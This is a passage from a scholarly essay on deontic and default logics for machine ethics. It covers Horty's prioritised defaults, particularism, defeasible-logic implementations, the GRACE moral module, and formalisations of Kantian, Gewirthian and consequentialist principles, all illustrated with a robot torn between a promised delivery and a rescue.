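- binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

Horty's slides *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons* use a simple definition of defeat, in which a triggered default defeats a weaker one if its conclusion implies that the weaker one's conclusion is false. This isn't enough for the robot, because "help" and "not deliver" are linked only by the robot's situation, not by logic alone. The promise rule would survive even if the rescue rule were stronger, so the ranking would make no difference.

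Parent (2011), in *Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic*, sets out a definition from Horty's other work that takes the facts into account. A default d is defeated in S if there are a set D′ of triggered defaults and a (possibly empty) set S′ of defaults in S such that:

1. Every default in D′ is stronger than d.
2. Every default in D′ is stronger than every default in S′.
3. If we replace S′ with D′ in the scenario, the resulting conclusions are consistent with the facts.
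4. Together with the facts, these conclusions imply that d's conclusion is false.

Suppose the rescue rule, d₂, is stronger, and consider the scenario {d₁}, in which the robot continues to Ana. Condition 2 allows us to replace d₁ with d₂ because d₂ is stronger. The new conclusion, "help", is consistent with the facts. Since the robot can't both help and deliver, it also implies that the robot doesn't deliver. So d₁ is defeated, even in the scenario that contains it.

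A scenario S is acceptable, or "proper" in Horty's terminology, if we can build it in stages. We start with no defaults. At each stage we collect the defaults that the previous stage triggers, leaving out any that are conflicted or defeated in S. The stages together must produce exactly S. Building S this way prevents defaults from supporting themselves. A default such as "help → help" is binding in the scenario that contains it, but no stage triggers it unless something else supports helping.

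An extension consists of everything that follows from the facts and the conclusions of a proper scenario. Parent describes it as the set of obligations the scenario generates. Because the extension includes the facts, "Ben has collapsed" is formally one of the robot's obligations. Deontic stit logic has the same quirk, because its agents ought to see to whatever is settled.

Some default theories have no proper scenario. Suppose one rule requires everyone to apply for a job, and a stronger rule requires anyone who applies not to apply. If we leave out the first rule, nothing counts against it, so it is binding and should be included. If we include it, it triggers the stronger rule, which defeats it. Horty suggests restricting which rules people may write, revising the definition of a proper scenario, or accepting that such theories have no extensions.

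Horty defines a reason as the premise of a triggered default. The promise is therefore a reason to deliver the medicine even when the rescue rule defeats the default that the promise triggers. Binding defaults provide good reasons.

### Three rankings for the robot

| Ranking | Proper scenarios | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue above promise | {d₂} | The robot ought to help Ben |
| Promise above rescue | {d₁} | The robot ought to continue to Ana |
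| Neither above the other | {d₁} and {d₂} | There are two extensions |

In the first two rows, the ranking determines what the robot must do, whatever the values in the designer's table. If the rescue rule is stronger, the robot must help Ben even when an ambulance is certain to come and continuing would therefore have the better outcome.

In the third row, neither default can defeat the other, but each is conflicted in the scenario that contains the other. Thomason (2012), reviewing *Reasons as Defaults*, explains two ways to derive oughts from the two extensions. On the conflict account, an agent ought to do whatever is in at least one extension. The robot ought to deliver the medicine and it ought to help Ben, but it has no duty to do both, because no extension contains "deliver and help". On the disjunctive account, an agent ought to do only what is in every extension, so the robot has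 a single duty, to deliver or help.

These are the same results as the join and the meet of constrained output. The conflict account would be absurd as a theory of belief. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he wasn't. Nobody should conclude that he both was and wasn't one. The claim that an agent has two duties it can't fulfil together is less obviously absurd. According to Thomason, Horty's book shows that both accounts are viable. Philosophers disagree about whether a logic may rule out such dilemmas.

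Thomason doubts that either account suits an agent that has to make plans. Intentions must be specific, and what several alternative plans have in common may not be a coherent plan. Horty also mentions picking one proper scenario arbitrarily, which he calls sensible but hard to turn into a relation of logical consequence. This may be the best option for a robot that has to act, as long as its designer regards both courses as acceptable.

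The duty to deliver or help is also open to doubt. It is in both extensions, but a different rule supports it in each, which makes it what logicians call a floating conclusion. Horty uses an inheritance example to warn against relying on such conclusions. Suppose each of your parents has $500,000. Your brother says that he will inherit your father's money and you will inherit your mother's. Your sister says that she will inherit your mother's money and you will inherit your father's. Both are usually reliable, and both accounts imply that you will inherit $500,000. But both could be wrong, so it would be rash to put down a deposit on a yacht. If we accept only conclusions that the same argument supports in every extension, the robot has no duty even to deliver or help, and may stand still.

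Knoks's *Moral Principles* reaches a similar result in a different way. In its simplified version of Horty's logic, a rule loses to any contrary rule that is at least as strong. If the promise and the rescue are equally strong, each cancels the other and the robot is again free to ignore both Ana and Ben. All these versions start from the same facts and the same two equally strong rules, so the versions support the practical fixing claim. Few designers would accept the robot standing still here, but one who chose the wrong version might not notice the problem until the robot did so.

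### Ross's duties and the need for a ranking

In prioritised default logic, a triggered default is like one of Ross's prima facie duties, and a binding default is like an actual duty. A defeated default is still triggered, much as Ross thinks a promise still matters when we are right to break it.

Ross left the weighing of conflicting duties to the agent's judgement. Prioritised default logic has no counterpart to this judgement, so somebody has to judge beforehand and enter the result as a ranking. This is easy for a single case, but a robot needs a ranking for cases that nobody has considered yet. Knoks points out that ranking the rescue of a drowning child above a promise to meet a friend for dinner doesn't mean that helping people always outweighs keeping promises, and in other situations the ranking will be different. If the ranking has to change from case to case, the logic represents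 the results of the judgement Ross described but provides no method for reaching them.

A ranking also can't easily represent reasons that add up. Nair and Horty describe an inconvenient wedding that Max would skip if only one of his two favourite aunts were going, but would attend to see both. The inconvenience outranks seeing either aunt alone. In Horty's logic, weaker defaults can't together defeat a stronger one, because every default in the defeating set has to be stronger than the one it defeats. The designer can add a high-priority default for seeing both aunts, but this seems to miss the connection between that reason and the reasons for seeing each aunt.

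Simply adding up reasons wouldn't always work either. Two symptoms may each be a reason to give a drug but together suggest a different disease for which the drug is wrong. Nair and Horty know of no successful account of how reasons combine. So even if the robot had a complete ranking of single promises against single rescues, that ranking wouldn't settle whether ten promises outweigh one minor rescue.

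Parent's own system, which adds priorities to constrained output, has to compare whole sets of rules. In one example, a company wants its employee Brown to visit London, Paris and Amsterdam, in decreasing order of importance. Brown has time for only two trips and can't combine London with Paris, so he should surely go to London and Amsterdam. Parent gets this result by comparing only the rules that the two possible sets don't share, which leaves London against Paris. A stricter principle ranks one set above another only if every rule in the first is at least as strong as every rule in the second. Amsterdam is the least important trip and belongs to both sets, so neither ranks above the other, and Brown may go to Paris and Amsterdam instead. Which trips Brown has to make therefore depends on the principle for comparing sets, as the call to the police did in the example of the Jiminy's smart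 home.

We may not be able to tell from a system's verdicts whether it follows Ross. Ross held that moral principles are contributory, meaning that they state what counts for or against an act. On a rival view they are hedged, meaning that they state what we ought to do but contain "unless" clauses, as in "keep your promises, unless a child needs help". Knoks models both views formally and proves that the contributory model is equivalent to a fragment of the hedged one, so any oughts we get by ranking reasons we could also get from rules with suitable exceptions.

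This logic can also express other ethical theories, as input/output logic can. A Kantian, for example, could rank perfect duties highest, and the philosopher Thomas Powers has proposed using default logic to test Kantian maxims. So the logic shares the structure of Ross's theory but can be used without accepting that theory.

### Arguing about priorities

The rankings so far were fixed in advance. But people also argue about which reasons matter more, and Nair and Horty note that legal disputes are often explicitly about this. Horty therefore allows statements about priority to appear in the facts and in the conclusions of defaults. The robot could have three more rules:

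- d₃: normally, rescue outranks promises (d₁ < d₂).
- d₄: if an ambulance is on its way, promises outrank rescue (d₂ < d₁).
- d₅: normally, d₄ outranks d₃ (d₃ < d₄).

There is a risk of circularity, because the priorities we use to choose a scenario themselves depend on a scenario. Horty deals with this by testing complete scenarios. We take a scenario, work out the priorities that follow from it and the facts, and check whether the scenario is proper under those priorities.

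If the robot knows that an ambulance is coming, only the scenario {d₁, d₄, d₅} passes, and the robot ought to continue to Ana. The scenario {d₂, d₃, d₅} fails because d₅ makes d₄ stronger than d₃, so d₄ defeats d₃. If the robot doesn't know of an ambulance, nothing triggers d₄, and the robot ought to help Ben. Both verdicts fit the values in the designer's table.

This brings the logic closer to Ross's judgement, because the priorities now depend on the situation. But the designer still has to supply d₅. Without it, the conflict between d₃ and d₄ would be unresolved whenever an ambulance was coming, and there would again be two extensions.

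### Excluding a reason

A reason can stop counting even when no stronger reason opposes it. If an object looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes everything look red, the object's appearance is no longer evidence of its colour, although the drug is no reason to think it is some other colour.

Practical reasons can be excluded in the same way. Horty adapts a case from the philosopher Joseph Raz in which Colin must decide whether to send his son to a private school. The school offers a good education, but sending the boy there would undermine public education. Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests, so he should disregard the effect on public education, however important it is.

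Horty represents this with a predicate Out, where Out(d) means that the default d is excluded and so can't be triggered. The default about public education has nothing to do with the boy's welfare, so it is excluded. The default about a good education is then unopposed, and Colin ought to choose the private school.

A military example counts against Horty's earlier proposal that excluding a reason means giving it a very low priority. A captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders the soldier not to do it, and a colonel orders the soldier to ignore the major. The captain's order should now stand. But if the colonel's order worked by lowering the priority of the major's order below some threshold, the captain's order, which ranks lower still, would also fall below it.

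In this system a weak default can exclude a strong one. Suppose a delivery company adds the rule "during a delivery, disregard the rule about people who have collapsed". The robot would then continue to Ana even if the rescue rule ranked far above every other rule in its program. Horty tentatively suggests protecting a default by adding to its conclusion that it is not excluded. A designer who wants to protect some duties from such instructions would have to think of this in advance.

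### Holism and particularism

Exclusion also matters in the dispute over particularism, one of three topics that Nair singles out as especially relevant to both ethics and deontic logic. Dancy argues for particularism from holism about reasons, the claim that reasons vary from case to case. In an example of Dancy's that Parent discusses, the fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if I find out that you stole it from the library.

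Holism allows that some reasons never vary. Dancy accepts that causing gratuitous pain may count against an act in every case, but he attributes this to what pain is like, not to reasons in general being constant. Dancy concludes from holism that moral thought doesn't depend on principles. If borrowing a book is sometimes a reason to return it to the lender and sometimes not, the principle "return what you borrow to the lender" seems to misdescribe what borrowing gives you reason to do.

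Horty's answer is to construct a set of principles that makes reasons behave holistically. In Parent's version there are two defaults:

- borrowed → return the book to you
- stolen → return the book to the library

The second default is stronger, and one of the given facts is that I can't return the book to both of you. If I know only that I borrowed it, the first default is binding. If I also know that you stole it, only the second is. The principles stay the same, but what they support changes with the facts. Holism is therefore compatible with a system of principles, so Dancy's conclusion doesn't follow from it.

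This example does not capture Dancy's claim that, once I learn of the theft, the borrowing is no reason at all to return the book to you. Horty defines a reason as the premise of a triggered default, and the first default is still triggered, so the borrowing is still a reason, although a defeated one. Parent avoids the problem by counting a premise as a reason only if its default belongs to the proper scenario. Another solution is to add a default by which the theft excludes the first one. The borrowing then triggers nothing, so it is no reason even by Horty's definition, and the principles are still fixed.

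Parent strengthens Horty's case by identifying contrary-to-duty obligations as a second source of holism, which neither Horty nor Dancy had noticed. In Chisholm's puzzle, your duty to help your neighbours is a reason to tell them you are coming, but not if you aren't going. Horty's logic gives the right result without any ranking, because the fact that you aren't going conflicts with the duty to go and triggers the default that you ought not to say you are coming. The logic also handles repeated violations, as when you ought to keep your promise, ought to apologise if you break it, and ought to be ashamed if you break it and don't apologise.

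Particularists could accept all this and keep their view. Horty shows that moral thought could rest on principles even if holism is true. This is enough to block Dancy's inference, but it doesn't show that moral thought does rest on principles. Somebody had to think of every exception in these models, and a particularist may doubt that any list of exceptions would ever be complete. Thomason raises a related difficulty about where an agent's defaults come from. If a rule fails in some case, the agent needs to know whether this is evidence against the rule or merely an exception to it, and Thomason is not sure that anyone has a good answer.

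A quicker objection to particularism is that it refutes itself, because "there are no moral principles" is itself a principle. Parent rejects this on the grounds that the statement is a claim about what morality is like, not a rule for how to act.

Prioritised default logic doesn't commit its user to an ethical theory. As in input/output logic, a particularist could write a separate rule for each fully described situation, but such rules would be useless in practice for programming a robot, because the situations it meets will rarely match a description exactly.

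### Vaccination rules and a refused examination

In *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, Dennis and Perea del Olmo implemented Horty's idea that ordinary oughts have exceptions in the logic programming language Prolog. They used an existing system called defeasible logic, which has three kinds of rules. Strict rules have no exceptions, defeasible rules are like defaults, and defeaters can block a conclusion but can't establish one.

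Their first case study is about Covid-19. By default, everybody ought to get vaccinated and wear a face mask, and anyone unvaccinated ought not to go to work or to the pub. People with a medical reason against vaccination don't have to get vaccinated, people with a mask exemption don't have to wear a mask, and key workers don't have to stay away from work. Ms C. and Ms L. are both unvaccinated, but Ms C. is a key worker and has a medical reason. The program derives that both ought to wear masks and avoid the pub, and that Ms L. ought also to get vaccinated and stay away from work.

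Dennis and Perea del Olmo think the main advantage of this approach is that it separates rules from exceptions. This makes the rules easier to understand for the people they affect, and it lets a programmer add exceptions without rewriting the original rules, which was useful when official guidance changed often.

The other case study comes from medical ethics. Mrs A. is 88 and has severe anaemia, perhaps from stomach bleeding, which could kill her without treatment. She refuses to be examined. The program gives these recommendations:

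| Information | What the doctor ought to do |
|---|---|
| Mrs A. has anaemia | Obtain consent, examine her, treat her and consult her next of kin |
| She has also refused treatment | The same |
| She has refused, and has a living will | Nothing |

Her refusal makes no difference in the second row because a default rule treats patients with anaemia as not in their right mind. The only medical basis for this is that anaemia can affect a person's decisions. A doctor would examine whether it had affected hers. The rule reverses the burden of proof, so an anaemic patient's refusal doesn't count unless she has a living will. This serious moral decision comes from the content the programmers supplied, not from the logic.

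In the last row, the rule about refused consent is formalised as a defeater, so it can cancel the duty to treat Mrs A. but can't create a duty to leave her alone. Because of this choice, the program doesn't derive that it would be wrong for the doctor to treat her against her will.

When rules conflict, Horty's logic can have several extensions, while defeasible logic produces a single set of conclusions and, if two opposing rules are unranked, accepts neither rule's conclusion. Dennis and Perea del Olmo added a condition meant to prevent the program from concluding both that someone ought to do something and that they ought not to, but left the proof for later.

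Their condition applies only to an act and its negation. From the robot's two rules, the program would derive that the robot ought to deliver and ought to help, without detecting a conflict. We could add rules that the robot ought not to deliver if someone has collapsed, and ought not to help if it has made a promise. But without a ranking, the four rules would block one another and the robot would have no duties.

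Dennis and Perea del Olmo also acknowledge that the program recommends both obtaining consent and examining Mrs A., but can't express that consent has to come first or that the examination depends on her answer. Nor can it reason from ends to means. From a government's duty to enable travel and the fact that vaccine passports would help, it can't derive a duty to introduce them. They suggest that if someone ought to bring about Y and X leads to Y, the logic should allow the conclusion that that person ought to do X. Without further restrictions, this would be dangerous because it would make every effective means obligatory. If setting off a fire alarm would bring help for Ben, the robot would have a duty to do so even if it could help him directly.

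### The moral module of GRACE

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) uses Horty's logic in a design for controlling AI agents. The design's moral module works out which types of action are permissible, and another part of the system chooses among them. The module applies defaults with variables, such as "if data X are sensitive, protect X", to whatever it observes. It learns new defaults and priorities from a moral advisor, who may be a person or a committee and has the final say.

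Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant based on a language model. It starts with a default to protect sensitive data and a higher-priority default to follow a patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The module recognises only the patient's location as sensitive, so it concludes only that the assistant must protect it, and the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The module adds a default to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above the default to protect sensitive data, because that was the default it had followed.

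The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene. Reporting outranks confidentiality, but there is no ranking between reporting and the patient's wishes. The module therefore returns two permissible options, to report the danger or to follow the wish, much as the disjunctive account would. The part of the system that pursues the assistant's other goals then makes the choice, on which the patient's life may depend.

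Confidentiality is on neither list, because the module treats the default about reporting as having defeated it. Horty's fuller definition of defeat gives a different result from the same facts, defaults and priorities. If the assistant follows the patient's wish, adding the default about reporting would mean removing the one about wishes, which is no weaker. Reporting therefore doesn't defeat confidentiality in this scenario, and the assistant would still have to keep the patient's location private.

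Jahn and colleagues maintain that an approach based on reasons needs no commitment to a unique "ethical ground truth". The logic accepts any defaults and any consistent ranking, but the module's conclusions depend on the advisor's views. The design also relies on their expectation that what counts as a reason will typically stay the same across settings, so that new settings add exceptions without undermining the existing defaults. This assumption is disputed, and Dancy's holism gives no ground for it.

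The module's learning method depends on that assumption. After one correction in a case where a life was at risk, the module ranks reporting above confidentiality in every later case of foreseeable harm, however slight. If the advisor later wants confidentiality to take priority when the risk is small, reversing the ranking would contradict the earlier correction, so the advisor would have to give the module a more specific reason.

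## Different ethical theories built in the same logic

A logic cannot settle the robot's duties by itself if the same logic accommodates rival ethical theories. Two small models showed that standard deontic logic leaves open the choice between Ana and Ben. Building a whole ethical theory in a logic, including its account of why acts are right, takes more work, but several researchers have done this in working programs.

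### Kant's test as a computation

Kant's best-known test of a maxim is whether it leads to a contradiction, and theorem provers are good at finding contradictions. Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, suggested that a machine could sort acts into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by testing their maxims for consistency. Such a test risks forbidding only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. The maxim "I will make a false promise to get money" produces a contradiction only if we add facts about promising, for example that nobody would believe promises if everyone made false ones. Powers therefore considered adding subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules.

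*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) distinguishes three views of how Kant's test works. It could check for mere consistency, apply commonsense practical reasoning, or search for coherence in a way similar to belief revision. According to the survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), deontic logic suits mere consistency, while commonsense reasoning needs something like Reiter's default logic. So a designer who has settled on Kant's ethics may still need to choose between logics.

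Philosophers also disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant had in mind. The philosopher Korsgaard distinguishes three interpretations:

- Logical: if everyone acted on the maxim, the act would be inconceivable.
- Teleological: the maxim could not be a law in a system of nature that has purposes.
- Practical: if everyone acted on the maxim, the act would no longer achieve its purpose.

The difference matters for acts such as killing. Suppose a mother kills her crying children to get some sleep. If all mothers did this, killing would still be conceivable, so the logical interpretation doesn't forbid it. But her own mother might have killed her as an infant, and she would not be alive to sleep. Her maxim is therefore self-defeating on the practical interpretation, which Korsgaard favours.

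Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, built the practical interpretation on top of a deontic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, in which O{A|B} means that A is obligatory in context B. A maxim has three parts: in circumstances C, do A for goal G. The main definitions are these:

- An agent wills the maxim if it does A whenever C holds.
- The maxim is effective for an agent if G comes about if and only if the agent wills the maxim.
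- The maxim is not universalisable if it would be ineffective when everyone willed it.
- The universal law: any well-formed maxim that is not universalisable is prohibited.

Singh added Kant's universal law as an axiom to Carmo and Jones's logic in Isabelle, a program for building and checking proofs. A tool that searches for counterexamples found a model of the original logic in which the universal law is false. The law therefore doesn't follow from that logic, and a designer who wants it has to add it.

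Singh then ran eight tests, drawn from moral intuition and the literature on Kant, on three versions of the logic. The base logic alone failed all eight. Another version added a principle from the philosopher Moshe Kroy, that an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. It passed two tests: it goes beyond the base logic, and its obligations apply to everyone alike. Singh's own version passed those two and the remaining six:

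- Obligations never contradict each other.
- A duty to do both A and B is equivalent to a duty to do A and a duty to do B.
- Acts that not everyone could perform are prohibited.
- The logic evaluates maxims, not just acts.
- It can prohibit acts that depend on a convention, such as false promises.
- It can prohibit natural acts, such as killing.

As printed, Singh's axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim. The eight tests don't detect this because none of them requires anything to be permissible. Singh intends a maxim to be well-formed if its circumstances (C) don't already contain the act (A) or the goal (G). But the printed formula requires "if C, then A" and "if C, then G" to be false in every world. An ordinary conditional is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false, so C must hold in every world and the agent must never do A. Such an agent never wills the maxim,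 so there is no world where everyone wills it. The statement that the maxim would be ineffective in such a world is then trivially true, and the axiom prohibits the maxim. Requiring only that C can hold without A and can hold without G would match Singh's intention better, but the tests would have to be run again.

The same problem affects Singh's most interesting example. Following Korsgaard, Singh argues that lying is wrong but joking is not, because a lie, unlike a joke, achieves its goal only if somebody believes it. The program returns both verdicts, but Singh assumes that the joker's maxim is well-formed, so the axiom prohibits joking too. Another example is Korsgaard's argument that you may lie to a murderer who comes to your door and asks where the intended victim is. Singh supplied three assumptions from that argument, but notes that the program's proof uses none of them.

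Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, presents a logic with separate operators for willing, causing and acting for a purpose. Singh's definition of willing doesn't mention the goal, so anyone who wills a maxim also wills every other maxim with the same act and circumstances. Olson's logic avoids this. In one example, Karli considers making a false promise to Jan to get money for travel. The test has three steps:

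1. Turn the maxim into a universal law: everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody.
2. Suppose that Karli wills both this law and her own maxim.
3. Look for a contradiction, using background facts. Nobody would believe promises under this law, so Karli wills a world in which her promise would not get her the money. But by acting on her maxim, she also wills that it would.

The maxim is therefore impermissible, even though the premises include no moral rule against lying. The method also distinguishes a murderer from a surgeon who makes the same cut, because their purposes differ.

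However, Olson's definition of obligation causes problems. It makes an act obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. Olson shows that it is impermissible never to help others in order to have leisure, and concludes that Karli ought to help somebody. But the purpose stays in the formula, so strictly she ought to help somebody in order to have leisure. The definition can also make the false promise obligatory as well as impermissible. Refraining from the promise is not a way of getting travel money. If we add this to the background facts, Karli can't consistently refrain in order to get the money, so refraining for that purpose is impermissible and the promise is obligatory.

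Given plausible background facts, Olson's test permits both of the robot's options. If everyone who wanted somebody to get help broke a promise, breaking promises could still free people to help. If everyone with medicine to deliver left somebody lying in the street, the medicine would still arrive. So even a logic designed for Kantian ethics doesn't determine which option the robot should choose.

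### Gewirth's argument in LogiKEy

Carmo and Jones's logic has also served as the basis for a different theory. Like Kant, the philosopher Alan Gewirth thought that reason alone could establish morality, but Gewirth began with what all agents must accept about themselves. In outline, the argument runs:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I therefore regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
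4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them.
6. Every agent that acts for purposes therefore has a right to its own freedom and well-being.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, reconstructed the argument in Isabelle and found it valid after minor repairs. They had to extend the deontic logic because the argument depends on the word "I". "I exist" is true whenever somebody says it, but it isn't a necessary truth, since the speaker might never have been born. They therefore evaluate sentences in a context, meaning a speaker and a world, and count a sentence as valid if, in every context, it is true at that context's world. This is weaker than requiring truth in all worlds.

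The proof doesn't establish that Gewirth was right, because needing something is not obviously the same as having a right to it. Anyone who doubts step 5 can reject the premise behind it and still accept the logic.

The formalisation uses the methods of LogiKEy, the framework in which Benzmüller and colleagues tested the data protection rules. LogiKEy translates deontic logics into higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as individuals. A deontic formula becomes a function that takes a world and returns "true" or "false". In standard deontic logic, for example, Op becomes the function that returns "true" at a world w if p returns "true" at all of w's ideal alternatives. Any theorem prover for higher-order logic can then prove theorems about obligation. The designer can get a different deontic logic by changing the definition or adding an axiom.

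Benzmüller and colleagues have translated the main types of deontic logic into higher-order logic. They report that the initial translation is difficult but that small changes are easy afterwards. Higher-order logic can accommodate deontic logics that conflict with one another, so it settles very little about obligation. The systems of Singh and of Fuenmayor and Benzmüller are better evidence against the strong claim that the logic fixes the ethics, because they share a logic that has its own principles about obligation.

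### Three treatments and eight principles

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia's *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (2017) presents a program that lets users change one part of an ethical theory at a time. The program has an action model that computes what happens, a causal model that determines what causes what, a model of the Good that evaluates the outcomes, and a model of the Right that determines which acts are permissible. It is written in answer set programming, a rule-based language in which "not p" means that the program can't establish p, so new information can overturn a conclusion, as in default logic.

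In their example, a doctor has three experimental treatments for a disease and considers giving each to 100 patients. Under Gamma, 30 of the 50 cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die. We can calculate the totals in the last two columns from the program's rules:

| Treatment | Cured | Die | Unchanged | Total for helpfulness | Total for the right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
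| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

If the Good consists in helpfulness, each cure counts as 1, each death as −1 and each unchanged patient as 0. Act utilitarianism then permits only Gamma. If the Good consists in respect for the right to life, anything that happens to a patient without violating this right counts as good, so an unchanged patient also counts as 1. Act utilitarianism then permits only Alpha. The logic, the medical facts and the definition of act utilitarianism are the same in both cases. The verdict changes because unchanged patients count as 1 instead of 0.

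Changing the model of the Right has an even larger effect. If the Good is helpfulness, each treatment is the only permissible one under some principle:

- Alpha is the only permissible treatment if the doctor must choose the act whose worst consequence is least bad.
- Beta is the only permissible treatment under the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits harm as a side effect but not as a means. Alpha does more harm than good, and Gamma uses some patients' deaths to cure others.
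- Gamma is the only permissible treatment under act utilitarianism.

A code that forbids killing rules out all three treatments, and so does the program's version of Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means. Rule utilitarianism permits all three, because the program treats them as instances of a single rule, "give uncertain cures", which does more good than harm overall. If each treatment had its own rule, rule utilitarianism would not permit Alpha.

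Some of these principles are only loosely related to the theories they are named after. The Kantian rule forbids any act that has an outcome involving people that wasn't the act's aim. The doctor aims only to cure, so a treatment that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged would be impermissible, even though the doctor would not be using that patient as a means to anything. Berreby and colleagues describe their rules as one of many possible translations. Answer set programming also has no built-in principles about obligation that could conflict with these theories, so it is less surprising that it accommodates so many of them.

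### The ant and the grasshopper

Different theories can also reach the same verdict in the same formal model. *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2019) uses Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper to compare consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, which focuses on character. In summer, each agent can either play or work to produce a surplus of food. In winter, those who played must ask a worker for food or starve. A diagram shows the possible states, the actions that lead from one to another, and whether each action promotes life or pleasure.

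A consequentialist who valued only immediate pleasure would tell the agents to play. Bench-Capon reaches the fable's moral by ranking the need for food above the need for self-fulfilment, using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. A deontologist can adopt a rule against playing, because everyone would starve if everyone played. For virtue ethics, Bench-Capon defines selfishness as putting one's own higher-level needs before somebody else's more basic ones. Playing is then selfish if the agent expects a worker to give up a winter feast to feed it, and imprudent if it doesn't. The agents should therefore work under all three approaches.

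Under all three theories, whether a worker should feed a hungry player in winter depends on why the player has no food. The player may have been idle, or the agents may have agreed to take turns working. The diagram doesn't distinguish these cases, so an agent that looked only at the current state could not give the right answer.

The approaches give different verdicts when something happens that the designer didn't foresee. Suppose the ant refuses to share and the grasshopper, which has a gun, shoots the ant. A consequentialist would say the refusal was wrong, though perhaps excusable, while a deontologist would say it was right because the ant followed the rules. Horty's dominance ought doesn't help here, because it compares only the outcomes that the designer put into the diagram.

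### Five principles called consequentialist

Even a designer who has settled on consequentialism still has to choose a formal principle. Limarga, Song and colleagues, in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, define five in the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world. Each selects the permissible plans from those available:

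- Utilitarianism permits a plan if no other plan has a better final state.
- Hedonism, as they use the word, permits a plan if it leaves things better than they were.
- No New Harm forbids a plan that causes a new harm if another plan would avoid it.
- Remove Harm forbids a plan that leaves an existing harm in place if another plan would remove it.
- Harm Avoidance imposes the requirements of both No New Harm and Remove Harm.

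They then check the principles against 15 properties. All five principles treat plans with the same final state alike, which Limarga and colleagues call the hallmark of consequentialism. But no two principles satisfy the same set of properties. For example, only hedonism judges a plan without comparing it to the alternatives. Only utilitarianism guarantees that at least one available plan is permissible, so under the other four a robot can be left with no permissible plan.

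This can happen to the robot with Ana's medicine. Suppose nobody will call an ambulance, and the designer lists two harms: Ben being left without help and the robot breaking its promise. The first harm already exists, while the second would be new.

| Principle | What the robot may do |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Help Ben |
| Hedonism | Depends on the value of the situation at the start |
| No New Harm | Continue to Ana |
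| Remove Harm | Help Ben |
| Harm Avoidance | Neither |

Limarga and colleagues find the same pattern in their example of a robot that has to deal with a fire in an office building. If injuries and damage to the building both count as harms, No New Harm requires the robot to evacuate the employees first, Remove Harm requires it to put out the fire first, and Harm Avoidance forbids every plan.

### When the language is too poor

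A designer can build a theory in a logic only if the logic's language can express the distinctions that the theory makes. The doctrine of double effect is a hard case because it depends on what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, permit an act that has both good and bad effects if it meets these conditions:

- The act is not forbidden in itself.
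- Its benefits exceed its harms by more than a set amount.
- The agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
- The agent would prefer not to be in a situation that requires the act.

Suppose two doctors give their patients Beta. One wants to cure them, and the other secretly wants some of them to die. The medical results are the same, but only the first doctor satisfies the condition about intention. Berreby and colleagues' program would permit both acts, because it treats a bad effect as intended only if it is a means to a good one. They acknowledge that they handle intentions only implicitly.

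Adding a predicate "intends" to an ordinary logical language would not be enough to represent intentions, because such a language always lets us replace one name for a person with another. If Ben is the mayor's brother, "the robot intends to help Ben" would imply that the robot intends to help the mayor's brother, even if the robot doesn't know that the mayor has a brother. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord warn that such languages quickly produce inconsistencies when used for knowledge, belief or intention. Their calculus has special operators for these states, and their theorem prover blocks such replacements.

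Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also had to define when one effect is a means to another. They delete from the facts about the situation every statement that mentions anything involved in the first effect. If the second effect then no longer occurs, the first was a means to it. This works for Gamma, because there are no organs to transplant without the patients who die. But if an operation leaves a scar before the patient recovers, the definition counts the scar as a means to the recovery, because deleting every statement that mentions the patient also removes the recovery. They admit that the definition is far from perfect. They also leave out the condition about what the agent would prefer, because reasoning about such hypothetical situations is computationally hard.

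Some other theories need different vocabulary. Olson's proof about false promises assumes that people believe promises only if nobody ever makes a false one, so a single liar would end promising. In reality, promising survives a few liars and might collapse if most people lied. Olson's logic can express "all" and "some" but not "most", which Olson plans to add.

*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) expresses three principles in a single notation. An act must be open to everyone who has the same reasons, it must maximise utility, and it must respect other people's autonomy. The first principle forbids stealing a watch merely because you want it and can get away with it, since shops would tighten their security if everyone with those reasons stole. Only the utility principle needs second-order logic, which can quantify over predicates. This is because the principle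 compares an act with every available alternative, and the paper represents acts as predicates. If acts were treated as objects, ordinary quantifiers would be enough for the same comparison.

A logic's language limits which theories a designer can build in it, but this doesn't support the strong claim that the logic fixes the ethics. A logic that can't express intentions doesn't imply that intentions are morally irrelevant, and adding an operator for them doesn't by itself make any act right or wrong. The programs are weaker evidence that a logic can accommodate Kant's or Gewirth's ethics in full, since they test only the formulas their designers wrote. Success with a few theories also doesn't show that a logic is neutral among all of them, because it may have theorems that conflict with another theory.

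## Do the theorems of a deontic logic rule out ethical positions?

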